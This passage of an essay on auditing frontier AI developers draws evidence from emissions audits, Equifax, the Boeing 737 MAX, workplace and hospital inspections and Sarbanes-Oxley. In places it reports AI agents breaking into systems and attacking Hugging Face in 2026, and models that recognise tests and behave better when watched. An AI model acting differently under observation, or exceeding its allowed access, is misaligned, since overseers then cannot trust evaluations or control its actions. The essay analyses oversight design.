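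Assigning auditors by lottery works well when there are hundreds of plants and plenty of firms that can measure smoke. There are only about a dozen frontier developers and perhaps a handful of capable evaluators, so a lottery might send a biology specialist to examine a cyber incident. The plants in Gujarat also had to accept an audit because a regulator could fine them or shut them down, whereas in most places a frontier developer that disliked its randomly chosen auditor could refuse to be audited.

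AI evaluators may also be more reliable than Gujarat's auditors were. METR publicly contradicted OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and Apollo has criticised its own ongoing pilot. At present, companies limiting what evaluators can see is a greater risk than evaluators inventing results. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't fix this, because a company could still refuse to show its minutes to the auditor it was assigned.

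Parts of the Gujarat system could still work. Suppose six developers each paid $1 million a year into a common fund and agreed on a pool of ten audit teams that had already passed security checks. Each year a lottery would match every developer with a team that had the right skills. The fund would hold back $600,000 to pay a second team to repeat a random tenth of the tests. Developers could then not reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and auditors could not be sure which of their findings the second team would check. The developers would also have to agree in advance which records every team may see, including the minutes and approval files.

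## Whether sound procedures are evidence of safety

Better rules for choosing and paying auditors made the auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but a truthful audit of procedures can still leave open whether a model is safe. Suppose an auditor with full access reports that a company followed every rule when it released a model. Anyone who concludes that the release was safe is relying on an argument with four premises:

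1. The company's records show what it decided, and on what evidence.
2. The decision followed the company's rules.
3. The rules are strict enough.
4. The tests behind the decision measure the real risk.

If all four are true, the model was probably safe enough to release. A governance audit can directly support the first two, because an auditor can compare records, logs and interviews with one another and with the rules. The third needs an adequacy review and a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and auditors have no special authority to make that judgement. The fourth depends on the science of model evaluation. An auditor can find out whether the approvers knew about a test's weaknesses, but can't fix them.

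Suppose a reader gives each of the first two premises an 80% chance of being true, and each of the last two a 70% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 31%. An excellent audit might raise the first two to 98% each and the combined probability to 47%, but even certainty about the first two would raise it only to 49%. The probability that the model is safe is higher than these figures, because it may be harmless even if everyone who approved it was careless, though in that case the company's procedures would not be good evidence of its safety.

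Procedures matter more to safety as models become more capable. Gomez and colleagues note that developers have concentrated on testing models partly because they could argue that a model was unable to do serious harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that once a model can do such harm, the risk depends increasingly on organisational controls. If a company's safety case assumes that staff respond to every critical alert within 30 minutes, the model's safety depends partly on whether they do.

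### Good files and poor practice

A company can keep excellent records of procedures that its staff don't follow. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, popularised this concern in his book *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that organisations respond to audits by making themselves easy to audit, and that checking can become a ritual that reassures people without improving the work. His later paper *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* adds that audit trails also shape the people who keep them. At a frontier AI developer, for example, a safety team might come to treat a release review as a form to complete, and write whatever will get it accepted in the section for dissent.

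The credit agency Equifax is a common example of paper compliance, but its case is more complicated. Equifax had no separate written policy on patching (installing updates that fix known security flaws) until 2015, according to the Senate report quoted in Dissent's *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Rips Into Equifax* (2019). It then audited its patching and found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities. In March 2017 the makers of the program Apache Struts issued a patch for a serious flaw. Hackers began using the flaw against Equifax two months later, according to Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018).

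The 2015 audit correctly found that practice at Equifax fell far short of policy, and the company still had serious problems with patching two years later. An outside certificate gave a much more favourable picture. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended* says that a subsidiary of the company's own auditor had certified the quality of its updating processes. Equifax told its staff to install the Struts patch within 48 hours, but they didn't. An auditor could have tested compliance with that rule by checking which version of Struts was running on fifty randomly chosen servers.

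The American regulator had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Late in development, Boeing had given the software more power to move the tail, but key certification engineers at the regulator didn't know about the change. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct this kind of fault, but the pilots in both crashes responded differently.

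An AI auditor could catch the first of Boeing's failures by comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released models. The assumption about pilots is harder to catch, because a safety analysis can look complete and have everyone's signature while resting on a mistaken belief about human behaviour. An AI company might similarly assume that its engineers will notice a misbehaving agent within minutes, and only an unannounced drill would show whether they do.

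These cases are good reasons to distrust audits that only review documents, but weaker reasons to give up auditing, since auditors can also check servers and run drills. Such tests cost more and require more access, so readers should check whether the auditor did any before taking a clean report as support for the second premise.

### What staff stop writing down

Audits can also damage the records they depend on. An engineer who expects an outsider to read her messages may raise a doubt in person instead of in writing. A manager may ask a company lawyer to commission a test that could have worrying results, so that the company can claim the results are confidential legal advice. After a few years of auditing, the files might contain fewer objections only because people have learned to make them aloud.

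Lawyers have a legitimate reason for some of this caution. American courts often hold that a company gives up the confidentiality of legal advice when it shows the advice to an outside auditor, so a plaintiff might then obtain it too. A frontier developer facing a lawsuit will think carefully before handing over a memo containing the line "we should have stopped this test". An internal auditor can usually read the memo without the company losing confidentiality, which is one practical advantage of using both internal and outside auditors.

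The best defence is to require a few specific records, so that an auditor can report a missing one as a finding. If the rules require a signed decision and a written answer to every objection before any release, a manager can't comply by writing less. Software can create other records automatically, such as the time of an alert or the version of a model. Sending a test result to a lawyer doesn't turn the facts in it into legal advice, so the company can give the auditor the result and withhold the lawyer's opinion of it.

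These measures protect formal records much better than informal ones, because nobody can require an engineer to be candid on Slack. An auditor can look for signs that staff have become more guarded, for instance by comparing the share of messages about safety tests that were copied to lawyers in the six months before the first audit and the six months after. If that share rose from 5% to 40%, the auditor should rely more on interviews and say so in the report. Auditors can also help by treating a frank written doubt as a sign that the process works. If the first audit criticises a team for recording a disagreement, the second will probably find no disagreements on record.

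### Strict rules and slow releases

Stricter rules and more thorough audits take time, so a company under competitive pressure has reason to resist them. Delaying a release also harms the public if the model would have done something useful, such as finding flaws in software before criminals do. Audits can take time away from safety work, as when an engineer spends two weeks finding old approval records for an auditor instead of repairing the monitoring system.

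Experience with financial audits suggests that the amount of audit work can grow over time. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the American government's audit office (GAO), a member of one company's audit committee said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member blamed changing demands from the auditors' regulator, which replied that its standard hadn't changed since 2007. Auditors who fear criticism from their inspectors may ask for more documents even if the rules stay the same.

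Yearly audits of procedures need not delay any release, and a company could reserve reviews of individual releases for its most dangerous models. At present, testing seems more likely to get too little time than too much. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A company that planned for a month of testing from the start would have less reason to treat it as a delay.

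A rule can be slow or expensive to follow and still not be strict enough to satisfy the third premise. To judge how strict it is, a reader needs to know what the company's limit on dangerous abilities allows. For example, if a model passes as long as it gives a novice no more than half the steps needed to make a pathogen, biologists have to assess how much those steps help.

### Whether the tests are good enough

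The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR that the science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results generalize much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more as researchers move from testing single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Yet the most important release decisions increasingly concern such groups.

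A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in similar conditions. But if the model recognised 950 of the tests, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. The upper limit then rises to about 6%, and in practice nobody knows exactly which 50 tests the model failed to recognise.

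Some release gates are worth auditing even before the science improves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal, which is useful to know. Tests can also establish danger more easily than safety. If a model helps an evaluator plan a cyberattack, the people approving its release know it has that ability, however poorly the test represents the real world.

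Approvers should therefore block a release after a bad test result until somebody explains the result or fixes the problem, and they should give a good result less weight if the test was short, narrow or easy for the model to recognise. A governance auditor can check, without solving the scientific problem, whether the approvers did this and whether anyone told them that the model seemed to recognise a test.

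### Workplace inspections

Audits may also make companies safer by changing what people do, as lower emissions at the audited plants in Gujarat suggest. Research on workplace inspections gives some idea of how large this effect might be. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that regulators had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that they hadn't. Injuries fell by 9.5% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims by 26%, according to a US Department of Labor document of the same title. Sales, employment and survival didn't noticeably change.

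The inspections were random, but the comparison wasn't a randomised trial. The Labor Department's reviewers explain that the researchers couldn't identify the full list of workplaces the regulator drew from, so they matched each inspected workplace with a similar one from the same industry and region. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later studied a national programme that did choose workplaces by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work, over the year they were chosen and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors never reached about a fifth of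 the chosen workplaces. Each inspection they carried out prevented about 0.8 injuries, at an average cost to the government of $3,400.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), which apparently uses the same programme, reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. The longer period probably explains some of the difference. An adjustment for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, as 24% were within three years, might also explain some of it. Together, the studies suggest that inspections reduce injuries, but probably by less than a tenth.

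This modestly supports having outsiders visit AI companies and look at real work. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. An AI auditor might likewise spend more time on agents with internet access than on a customer-service chatbot. But the researchers used data on thousands of workplaces to predict where inspections would help, and there are only about a dozen frontier developers.

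The comparison also has the same weakness as the one with Gujarat, because workplace inspectors have clear standards and legal powers that AI auditors usually lack. Workplace injuries are also common enough for researchers to count.

### Hospital inspections

Inspectors visit hospitals in the United States unannounced to decide whether to accredit them. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with about 245,000 admissions during visits and 1.46 million in the other weeks.

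Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during visits. When the researchers assigned the visits to random dates 1,000 times, the real dates showed a bigger fall in mortality than 99.5% of the random assignments.

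The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left, which supports the worry that a yearly audit can give too favourable a picture. The result also suggests that a company benefits somewhat from having assessors present more of the time, though we can't tell from the study whether staff would stay vigilant if the inspectors never left.

Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect didn't seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were paying closer attention. Closer attention might have helped at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff understood an alert but let the hacking test continue. It would be much less useful against a dangerous ability that no existing test can detect.

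Evidence on hospital accreditation is mixed. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of effects on patients, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. Another study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths. Good hospitals may also be more likely to seek accreditation, which would make it look more effective than it is. Similarly, careful AI companies may be more likely to volunteer for an audit.

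### Audits of financial controls

The closest parallel to a governance audit comes from accounting. After scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the internal controls that a listed company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Many small companies are exempt, so researchers can compare companies with and without the audit.

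Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt firms saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that those that wrongly claimed to have effective controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they left the problems unfixed. Investors in these firms also learned late about problems that eventually reduced the firms' market value by $935 million. According to freewritings.law's *Section 404(b) auditor attestation real costs* (2018), about 9.3% of the exempt firms that said their controls were effective were wrong, and the audit would have lowered this to 5.8%.

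Other researchers are less convinced that the audit helps. Four accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies just above and just below the $75 million in publicly held shares at which the requirement generally begins, since these companies should otherwise be similar. Companies that needed the audit paid about 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher overheads. The professors found no evidence that these companies' accounts were more reliable or that their reports on controls were more informative to investors.

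In 2020 the regulator exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million from the audit, and few of them chose to keep it. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024), by the same professors, found no decline in the quality of controls or accounts afterwards.

The two groups partly measured different things. Ge and colleagues asked whether companies told the truth about their controls, and the four professors mainly asked whether the accounts were accurate. An audit could make companies more honest about their controls without making their accounts much more accurate. At an AI company, the equivalent would be more honest records of release decisions but no safer models. However, both groups studied small companies, most of which probably had simple accounts. A frontier developer with thousands of employees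 and new products every few months has more ways for a control to fail.

These studies can also be used to estimate how often audits miss weak controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Only 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The rest had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised once the problem was public.

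Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have unreliable accounts, and auditors also wrongly criticise 5% of the 900 sound ones. Both figures are assumptions, but with GAO's percentages they give:

| | Favourable opinion | Adverse opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 companies with unreliable accounts | 66 | 34 |
| 900 companies with sound accounts | 855 | 45 |
| Share of these opinions that went to unreliable companies | 7% | 43% |

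Before a financial audit, an investor would put the chance of unreliable accounts at 10%. A favourable opinion lowers it only to 7%, while an adverse one raises it to 43%. If governance audits of AI companies are about as sensitive, a bad report should alarm readers much more than a good one reassures them. Governance audits may well be less sensitive, because accountants have had decades of practice.

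The way a company describes an audit can also give false comfort. A company that says "Independent auditors have confirmed that our model is safe" is claiming the conclusion of the whole argument, when the auditors may have examined only the first two premises. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating at the top of each report which premises they tested, and by requiring the company to quote that statement whenever it mentions the audit.

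### Auditing outcomes instead

If procedures are such uncertain evidence, a regulator could ignore them and judge companies by results. A company couldn't then meet the standard just by keeping good records, and it could look for the cheapest way to be safe instead of following a prescribed checklist. Researchers likewise judged the workplace inspections by injuries rather than by how many employers had a safety manual.

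The outcomes people fear most are too rare for a regulator to estimate their risk by counting them. Suppose the public would accept a one in 10,000 chance that a release causes a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the chance was no higher, a regulator would need to see about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe. A dozen developers that each released a model every 110 days would make about 40 releases a year, so this would take about 750 years. After one year without a catastrophe, the regulator could rule out, with the same confidence, only a risk above about 7% per release.

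A company can also have a clean record because it was lucky. If a reckless company runs a 1% risk of catastrophe with each release, it has about a 90% chance of making ten releases without one. Its record would then look as safe as that of a company that had been careful every time. And if a catastrophe did happen, the evidence of recklessness would come only after people had been harmed.

A regulator could count smaller events, such as escapes from a sandbox or successful attacks on a filter. These happen often enough to show trends, but a company that faces penalties for each one has a reason to define them narrowly or not to look for them. Counts of small events may also be a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe. In the hospital study, standard indicators of patient safety did not change significantly in the weeks when fewer patients died. Similarly, a model that rarely escapes from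 a sandbox by accident might still help someone design a weapon.

Measuring outcomes in staged tests avoids some of these problems. An auditor can hire people to attack a filter 1,000 times, or run repeated unannounced drills, and count how often the safeguards work. Such tests suit anything that happens often or that an auditor can safely imitate. Nobody can reverse or repeat a decision to publish a model's weights, so an auditor has little to examine beforehand except the tests, the reasoning and the people who approved it.

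Evidence from outcomes can arrive late, as it did in the summer of 2026. An auditor who counted known break-ins by OpenAI's agents on 1 July would probably have found none, because OpenAI hadn't yet learned about the Medicare files and the attack on Hugging Face was still ten days away. But by reading the ticket about the 27 June alert, the same auditor would have found that staff had let a dangerous test continue.
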